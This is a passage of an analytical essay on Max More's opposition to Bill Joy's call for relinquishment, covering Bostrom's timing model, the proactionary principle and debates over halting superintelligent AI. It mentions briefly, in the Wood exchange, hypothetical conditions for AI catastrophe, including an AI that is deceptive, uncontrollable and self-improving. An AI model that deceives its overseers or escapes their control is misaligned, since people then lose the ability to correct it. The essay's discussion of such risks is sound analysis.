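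Under those models, safety research should also go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then being ready to pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. This supports More's view that delay is harmful, but not his advice to accelerate throughout. Bostrom also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

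Haggstrom did not take that disclaimer at face value. In *Full speed ahead*, he read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to cite the life-years calculation to support acceleration, even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, but that it was worth finding out what that view implies.

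### The debate of January 2026

More repeated the ageing argument on 9 January 2026, in an online debate with Yudkowsky, Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the extropians' mailing list. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides with the transhumanists, More stressed the risk of not using advanced AI, which could stop ageing from killing everyone now alive. He also raised the objection about authoritarian control that he had put off in 2000. According to the unsigned summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he argued that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat to freedom.

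Yudkowsky, who proposes a ban enforced by treaty, told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That seems right for the ageing argument. He does not want people to die of old age, but if superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will receive the cure. The argument can persuade someone who puts the risk at 20 percent but not someone who puts it at 99 percent, so More also had to dispute the probability. He asked why many AIs with different starting points and different training would all turn against humans. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to people, would be as bad for humans as an AI with one.

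More has also become less confident about the benefit since 2000. According to Turing Church, he doubts that current AI designs will solve ageing in the immediate future. If he is right, pausing them would cause fewer deaths than his argument suggests. But he also doubts that they will lead to superintelligence, and if he is right about that, the pause is less necessary.

A cure for ageing may not need superintelligence. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, argues that funding experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice would reduce the risks from AI, because people who expected a cure from elsewhere would be in less of a hurry. Wood works part-time for the foundation that runs the experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but Bostrom's model supports it. Bostrom writes that if researchers were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years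 for superintelligence, since most people alive could still expect to see it. Joy could not have given this answer if he had meant to give up genetics altogether, because he would have had to stop work like the mouse experiments.

### Future generations

The main reply to More's calculation is that it leaves out nearly everyone extinction would affect. Bostrom made this case himself in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses about a billionth of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to ten million years, and the cut needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.77 percentage points to a ten-millionth of a point. On this view, the 63 million deaths in each year of delay are a terrible loss but hardly affect the decision.

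One answer is that people who never exist lose nothing, so we have obligations only to people who are alive now or will exist whatever we do. More does not defend this view, but his essay fits it, since all the victims he mentions are living people. Most people would find the view hard to accept in full, because it implies that if everyone alive agreed to have no children, the end of humanity would be no loss beyond its effect on them.

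More could better reply that Bostrom's argument supports delay but counts against permanent relinquishment. If the future is valuable because of what people could eventually achieve, permanently banning the technologies they would need could lose most of that value.

The comparison with Pascal also fits this argument better than it fits Joy's. If a billion years of civilisation are at stake, a reduction in risk too small to measure seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Some respond by putting an upper limit on how valuable any future can be, which keeps tiny probabilities from dominating decisions.

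*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes another objection, which helps More. It describes a world government that would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction by bioterrorism, but would also make the future 5 percent less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity. The expected value of the future is 99 percent of its potential without the government and 95 percent with it, so the safer choice is worse. The figures are invented, but by the same reasoning More could accept the importance of future generations and still oppose relinquishment, provided he could show that enforcing it would do lasting damage. However, the paper also lists delaying advanced AI, to give people more time to deliberate, among the ways to improve the long-term future.

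### Is survival enough?

More also disagreed with Joy about values. He wrote that Joy seemed to value "safety, stability, and caution above all", while More himself valued the relief of humanity's ills, challenge and the drive to go beyond existing limits. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". He concluded that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress, even if it improved the odds of survival.

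This is less reckless than it sounds, since most people accept some danger for a better life. Suppose relinquishment would eliminate a 30 percent risk of extinction. Someone who judged by expected value would still reject it if the future with the technologies, provided humanity survived, was worth more than about 1.4 times (1/0.7) the future without them. A transhumanist could easily believe that. But then the argument becomes another comparison of risks and benefits. Because extinction would end both knowledge and progress, valuing them gives More no reason to ignore the risk.

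More also misdescribes what Joy wanted to protect. Joy wrote that people need "meaningful challenges and sufficient scope" to be happy, and he wanted them to have outlets for their creative forces other than perpetual economic growth. He drew on the French writer Jacques Attali in preferring a utopia of fraternity, founded on altruism, to one of near immortality. Joy too wanted more than survival, but he disagreed with More about what makes a life good.

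Joy and More both appealed to Friedrich Nietzsche. Joy quoted a passage in which Nietzsche says that faith in science cannot come from "a calculus of utility", because the will to truth constantly proves useless and dangerous. Joy took this as a warning that truth might become a dangerous substitute for God. More replied that Joy had understood Nietzsche very poorly, and that Nietzsche despised the English utilitarians and *liked* the danger in the search for truth. More quoted the prophet of Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, who says that the most cautious people ask how man may be preserved, while he alone asks how man shall be overcome. More suggested that Nietzsche's "overman" might be the transhuman who merges biology with the technologies Joy feared.

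More is right that Nietzsche would have made a poor ally for a policy of safety, but Joy understood the quoted passage better than More allows. It comes from section 344 of *The Gay Science*, where Nietzsche argues that science still rests on the faith, inherited from Plato and Christianity, that truth is divine. He questions the unconditional pursuit of truth, which More wants to defend. The link between the overman and technology is More's own addition, and scholars still dispute it. For Nietzsche, overcoming mainly means creating new values and mastering oneself, so a person could have every implant More hoped for without doing either.

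### Who agreed to the risk?

More quotes another line from *Zarathustra*, in which life says that it would rather perish than give up overcoming itself. People can make that choice for themselves. A mountaineer may accept a 10 percent chance of death to reach a summit, but may not force a stranger to take the same risk. People who develop a technology that could end the species take that risk for everyone else, including children and people who would be content with mere survival. This objection is especially serious for More, because his politics rest on individual liberty and he attacks relinquishment as coercive.

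More could reply that relinquishment coerces people too. A ban would stop a dying person from getting a treatment that others were willing to develop, and that person has not agreed to the ban either. This is a good argument against a ban on medicine, and it shows that nobody can require unanimous consent, since neither policy would get it. But the two cases are not equal, because someone who dies of old age under a ban still gets an ordinary lifespan, while someone who dies in a catastrophe may lose most of theirs.

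Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness. A heart patient decides about their own operation, but superintelligence would be one operation on 8 billion patients, many of whom feel well. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests conflict and that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from haste. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone in their late eighties has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying, so they would need a cut of about ten points. These break-even values differ by more than a hundredfold, which the average of 0.77 points doesn't show.

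Bostrom thinks it would be a mistake to settle this in favour of the young on the grounds that the old have already had a full life. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. More would surely agree with Bostrom. But if everyone's life counts, so does everyone's view of the danger, and More proposes no way for people to express it. Although he was confident that six billion people would never agree to relinquish the technologies, he did not ask whether they would agree to the risk of extinction.

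## More's alternative and the proactionary principle

Besides faster development and better defences, More's Extropy Institute essay proposed that people absorb machine intelligence into their bodies and organisations, refine their emotions, and find a philosophy better suited to rapid change. His later work on the subject was mostly philosophical, and its main product was the proactionary principle, a rule for deciding when to restrict a technology.

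### Merging with machines

More took the phrase "embrace and extend" from the software business. He wrote that dominant companies used to suppress disruptive inventions, but Microsoft and Cisco adopted and built on them. He argued that humanity should do the same with artificial minds, and thought that doing so faster and more continuously would lower the risk of a runaway. Microsoft was a poor example to use with Joy, because Joy's company, Sun, was then suing Microsoft for adopting its Java language and extending it in incompatible ways.

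The analogy works only if the absorber is stronger. Microsoft could absorb a small rival's idea because it had more engineers and money, but a superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than the people trying to absorb it. Merging would therefore have to happen before a superintelligence exists, and biology makes merging slow. A brain implant needs surgery and years of trials, while a company can copy a new AI model to another data centre in hours.

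Merging, like relinquishment, also needs almost everyone to cooperate. If most people merge with their machines but one laboratory builds a superintelligence that isn't integrated with humans, the danger remains. More gave no reason to expect every developer to choose the integrated design. He could answer that enhanced humans would be able to defend themselves, but a system that has to wait for a human brain may lose to one that doesn't, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second while chips switch billions of times.

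More did not rely on merging alone, since he called for limits on runaway AI in the Extropy Institute essay. Kurzweil did not think gradual merging settled the matter either. In 2004 he called unfriendly AI "the most daunting challenge of all". He suggested police nanomachines as a defense against runaway nanomachines, but nothing comparable against AI.

To address human malice, More recommended research on emotions like Joseph LeDoux's *The Emotional Brain*. He hoped that people who could edit their own motives would be less easily corrupted by power. This would help with dangerous people who wanted to become less dangerous, but most of them probably don't, and More's politics rule out forcing the treatment on them. A dictator might also prefer to use the technology to make his subjects obedient.

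More thought that worldviews rooted in old myths made people fear change needlessly. His example was the Pope's objection to cloning, which he said would apply equally to identical twins.

### The summit of 2004

In October 2003 President Bush's bioethics council published *Beyond Therapy*, a report sceptical of using biotechnology to enhance healthy people or slow their ageing. The Extropy Institute responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online conference held from 15 to 29 February 2004. In a press release the day before it opened, the institute promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the report and the precautionary principle (Extropy Institute, 2004). The precautionary principle is a family of rules that justify restricting a potentially harmful activity before the harm has been scientifically established.

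In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, one of the summit's keynotes, Kurzweil (2004) rejected Joy's proposal by name, along with the environmentalist Bill McKibben's view that people already have enough technology. Most of his reasons repeated his 2000 reply to Joy. He added that stopping the GNR technologies would take a totalitarian system, which was the objection More had put off.

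More himself connected Joy with precaution in July 2005, in a lecture at a nanotechnology workshop in Vermont. In the published text, *Proactionary Nano-Policy*, More (2006) called Joy's policy "precautionary relinquishment" and described it as a version of the precautionary principle. He quoted Joy's passage on verification, called it terrifying, and offered the proactionary principle in place of precaution. But in his chapter on the principle in *The Transhumanist Reader*, More (2013) mentioned neither Joy nor the 2000 essay. He traced the principle only to the summit, although he listed the same extinction risks Joy had written about: superintelligent AI, self-replicating nanomachines and engineered viruses.

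The documents therefore show that the proactionary principle was More's answer to precaution, and that by 2005 he regarded Joy's policy as a case of precaution. They do not show that he developed the principle out of his reply to Joy, but this is a reasonable inference, since the principle and the reply have much in common.

### The versions of the principle

The first version, by More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, was a draft for public comment with seven factors:

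1. People who want to restrict a technology bear the burden of proof.
2. Decision-makers should judge risks by the available science and not by popular perception.
3. They should deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.
4. They should treat natural and technological risks alike.
5. They should count the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology.
6. They should consider restrictions only if the potential harm is both significantly probable and severe, and should keep them in proportion to it.
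7. They should rank threats by several criteria, such as how soon, how certain and how lasting the harm would be.

Version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* is dated 29 July 2005, nine days after the lecture. In it, More said there were nine component principles but listed ten. He added openness to everyone affected, simplicity of method, and a trigger that makes decision-makers revisit the question once conditions may have changed. He also spelled out what objectivity requires, including disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and audits.

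More continued to revise the principle. In *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft posted to the extropians' list in November 2005, More (2005) merged the rule about known threats into the general ranking and added respect for people's different values. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008), he asked that restrictions be as narrow as possible and be reviewed early enough to correct mistakes affordably. By 2013 he had five components, which he called "Pro-Actions". He seems to have taken the term from the writer Kevin Kelly, who had already condensed the ten components into five in The Technium's *The Pro-Actionary Principle*. Kelly wanted people to try new technologies immediately, test them for as long as they exist, and find better uses for harmful ones instead of banning them.

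Two of these ideas come from the 2000 essay, in which More complained that Joy undercounted the benefits people would lose and that people accepted death from ageing because it was natural. The burden of proof, the rule of proportion and the scheduled review are new. They turn an argument against one policy into a procedure that could, at least in theory, approve a restriction. The components omit the essay's call for open societies to speed up so that they can defend themselves. More returned to it in the discussion around the components in 2013, writing that if some groups try to make superbugs, others had better develop ways to defeat them even faster.

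### Strong and weak precaution

More objected that the precautionary principle assumes the worst case, distracts from established dangers, treats restrictions as harmless, ignores the benefits of technology, puts the burden of proof on innovators, and conflicts with the common law, which holds people liable for harm in proportion to how foreseeable it was.

These objections are strong against one formulation that More quoted, which forbids introducing a technology without scientific proof that it will do no harm. Aspirin and electricity could not have met that standard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that strong precaution forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk.

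But Sunstein did not object to weaker versions of the precautionary principle. In the 2005 text, More distinguished rules about any harm from rules about serious or irreversible harm, and quoted the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says only that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Yet he concluded that "all versions" were inadequate, which does not follow from his six objections. In February 2000, two months before Joy's essay, the European Commission had published guidelines with three requirements that More's principle also contains: precautionary measures should be proportionate, rest on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and remain open to review.

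His 2013 example has a similar weakness. The "well-known version" he quoted came from Søren Holm and John Harris, two bioethicists who had formulated the principle to attack it. The philosopher Jonathan Hughes argued in *How Not to Criticize the Precautionary Principle* (2006) that their objections do not refute more sensible formulations.

More's better complaint is that people cannot apply the precautionary principle literally, so they apply it selectively, which gives regulators arbitrary power. Vague rules do make this more likely, but his own rule has the same problem whenever someone must decide which probabilities are "significant".

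Joy's worry fits More's category of weak precaution, because extinction is serious and irreversible. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner wrote that it is reasonable to guard against the worst case when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what they can get safely, and could face unacceptable outcomes from the alternatives to caution. Superintelligence arguably meets the conditions about probabilities and outcomes, but More would deny that it meets the one about gains, since he finds mere survival inadequate.

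Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipińska criticised the principle more sympathetically in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They shared More's enthusiasm for risk but gave the state a large role in supporting it, including compensating people harmed by failed experiments. More relied mainly on liability, which helps only people who can identify someone to sue.

### Testing a halt on superintelligence

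Take a treaty to halt the training of superintelligent AI, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. More's ten components of July 2005 bear on it as follows:

| Component | What it implies for a halt |
|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who want the halt must prove their case. |
| Objectivity | Disinterested experts should forecast the risk by an explicit method. Such experts are scarce, since many work for AI companies or campaign for a halt. |
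| Comprehensiveness | Lost cures count against the halt, but less if people can still use existing AI and specialised medical systems. |
| Openness | Decision-makers should hear from everyone affected, which here means the whole world. |
| Simplicity | This has little bearing, because it concerns how people decide and not what they decide. |
| Triage | Diseases that kill people now come before a hypothetical catastrophe. |
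| Symmetrical treatment | Extinction by AI matters as much as extinction by an asteroid, and a death from old age as much as a death caused by a machine. |
| Proportionality | The catastrophe must be both significantly probable and severe. Nobody can adapt to extinction, so More's discount for adaptation does not apply. |
| Prioritisation | Threats to human life come first, and irreversible harms outrank transient ones. But immediate threats outrank distant ones, and certain threats outrank uncertain ones. |
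| Renew and refresh | The treaty needs a trigger for review, so it cannot simply run for ever. |

A halt could pass this test, a change from 2000, when More rejected global relinquishment outright. Whether it does depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts that probability at 20 percent would surely call it significant, but More gives no threshold for deciding whether 1 percent or 0.1 percent also counts.

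More proposed treating natural and technological risks equally in order to protect technology, but this principle may be the best argument for restricting AI. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million, and governments still pay astronomers to look for dangerous objects. Anyone who accepts Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI should want governments to do far more about that risk.

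The components also conflict. Extinction remains hypothetical until it happens, so a strict reading of triage would rank every extinction risk, even nuclear war, below every known disease. More's instruction to "prefer the measure with the highest expectation value" leads to a different ranking. Suppose one measure would stop a disease that is certain to kill a million people, and another, at the same cost, would remove a 1 percent chance of extinction. The second would save 82 million lives on average. Yet More tells decision-makers to find the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats", which here favours stopping the disease. In the same sentence he gives priority to irreversible harms, which favours preventing extinction, and he does not say which priority comes first.

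Because the proactionary principle puts immediate threats first, superintelligence would have ranked low in 2005, when it seemed remote to nearly everyone. Many of the people building AI now expect it within a few years, so it ranks much higher, but there is less time left to prepare. In 2013 More made early action even harder to justify under the principle, writing that greater uncertainty leaves "less justification" for major policy changes. Advocates of precaution deny that uncertainty excuses inaction, whereas More treats it as a reason for inaction. He does not apply the same caution to developers, although training a superintelligence would be a bigger change than most policies.

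In his published Vermont lecture, More called the principle "neither inherently biased against innovation nor against caution". That is hard to square with its first component, which puts the burden of proof on critics. A burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce, and nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves before someone builds one. Critics may therefore be unable to prove danger in time, though developers might never be able to prove safety if the burden were theirs. Putting the burden on critics makes sense for harms that people can survive and correct. It is much less attractive when the risk is extinction, because a mistaken approval would be permanent, while a mistaken halt can usually be reversed.

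### The exchange with David Wood

More applied the principle to AI in *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity* (2023). In a friendly reply, *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) objected that More had reduced the choice to stopping AI or hurrying to get its benefits, and left out responsible development. More answered three days later that he had never proposed seeking the benefits without safety measures. He pointed to his essay's list of measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, including liability for creators and users, product recalls and insurance. He said that if he had wanted speed above all else, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability.

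More and Wood also disagreed about how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. More had quoted the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions for one, including that the AI be agentic, uncontrollable, deceptive and self-improving. Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* introduced the list as a counterpart to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations. If all eight conditions are necessary and independent, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, or 0.4 percent if each is 50 percent likely. Wood replied that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, so the probabilities of those ways should be added.

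Estimating the total risk takes both operations, multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route to disaster and then combining the routes. If four independent routes each carried a 5 percent risk, the total would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 percent. Krishnan's product is also very sensitive to its inputs, since eight conditions at 90 percent each give 43 percent. The conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a highly intelligent agent is probably harder to control and better at deceiving people. Some may not even be necessary, since an AI could be catastrophic without being unique.

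More conceded part of the point. He said he had felt uneasy about multiplying, and had presented his own factors as obstacles to disaster without multiplying them. He agreed that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks, but still thought his approach was mostly appropriate for the specific scenario of AI doom. But doom could also happen in several ways, so he should have conceded more.

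More and Wood still disagreed about regulation. Wood distinguished harm, from which people can recover and learn, from ruin, from which they cannot, and wanted stricter rules where ruin is possible. More replied that a central "Department of AI" would almost always regulate harmfully, and cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a classic example. He had long held this view. In the Vermont lecture, he had argued that regulators tend to over-regulate because dangers are easier to see than benefits, and that no terrorist would submit a weapon to an agency for approval. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards.

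Nuclear power is a fair warning about central regulation, but commercial aviation has had central regulators for decades and has grown enormously while becoming much safer. The aviation example only partly supports Wood, because regulators learned much from crashes, and nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ruined everyone.

More's reliance on liability is also weakest when the risk is ruin. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts partly remedy this by imposing punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. That would make liability a stronger check on AI, but it works only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe.

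### A surge instead of a Singularity

More published two essays on the Singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, in 2025: *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* in June and *The Non-Singular Singularity* in August. The Singularity is the idea that machines smarter than people will bring abrupt and overwhelming change. More expects a surge of progress instead. Businesses took a long time to reorganise around electricity and personal computers, and he thinks old systems, regulation and public distrust will slow AI in the same way. He also doubts that human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent, because faster processing alone does not produce better understanding.

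More's view predates recent AI. According to 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), he already found the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" and expected one or more surges that might trail off. He had made the economic argument as early as 1998, in a comment called *Singularity Meets Economy*. The view also supports his case for merging, since people have more time to absorb machines that improve gradually.

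However, most of these brakes slow the use of AI across the economy. A laboratory that uses one model to develop the next, as laboratories now do, does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. There is also some tension in citing regulation as one reason not to fear a runaway while arguing for less regulation.

More has changed his policy less than his emphasis. In 2000 he ranked runaway AI among the greatest dangers and told open societies to accelerate. By 2013 he was complaining that some transhumanists had become "excessively focused on hypothetical risks and apocalyptic imaginings", and in 2023 he listed obstacles to AI doom. He has become less worried about AI but somewhat more cautious about policy, and he now accepts measures that would slow development. He still presumes in favour of innovation and distrusts central control, and in the January 2026 debate he again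 opposed stopping AI.

In the August essay, More wrote that it was important to discuss whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Deliberately avoiding one would mean that some developers chose not to build something they could, which is a fine-grained form of relinquishment.
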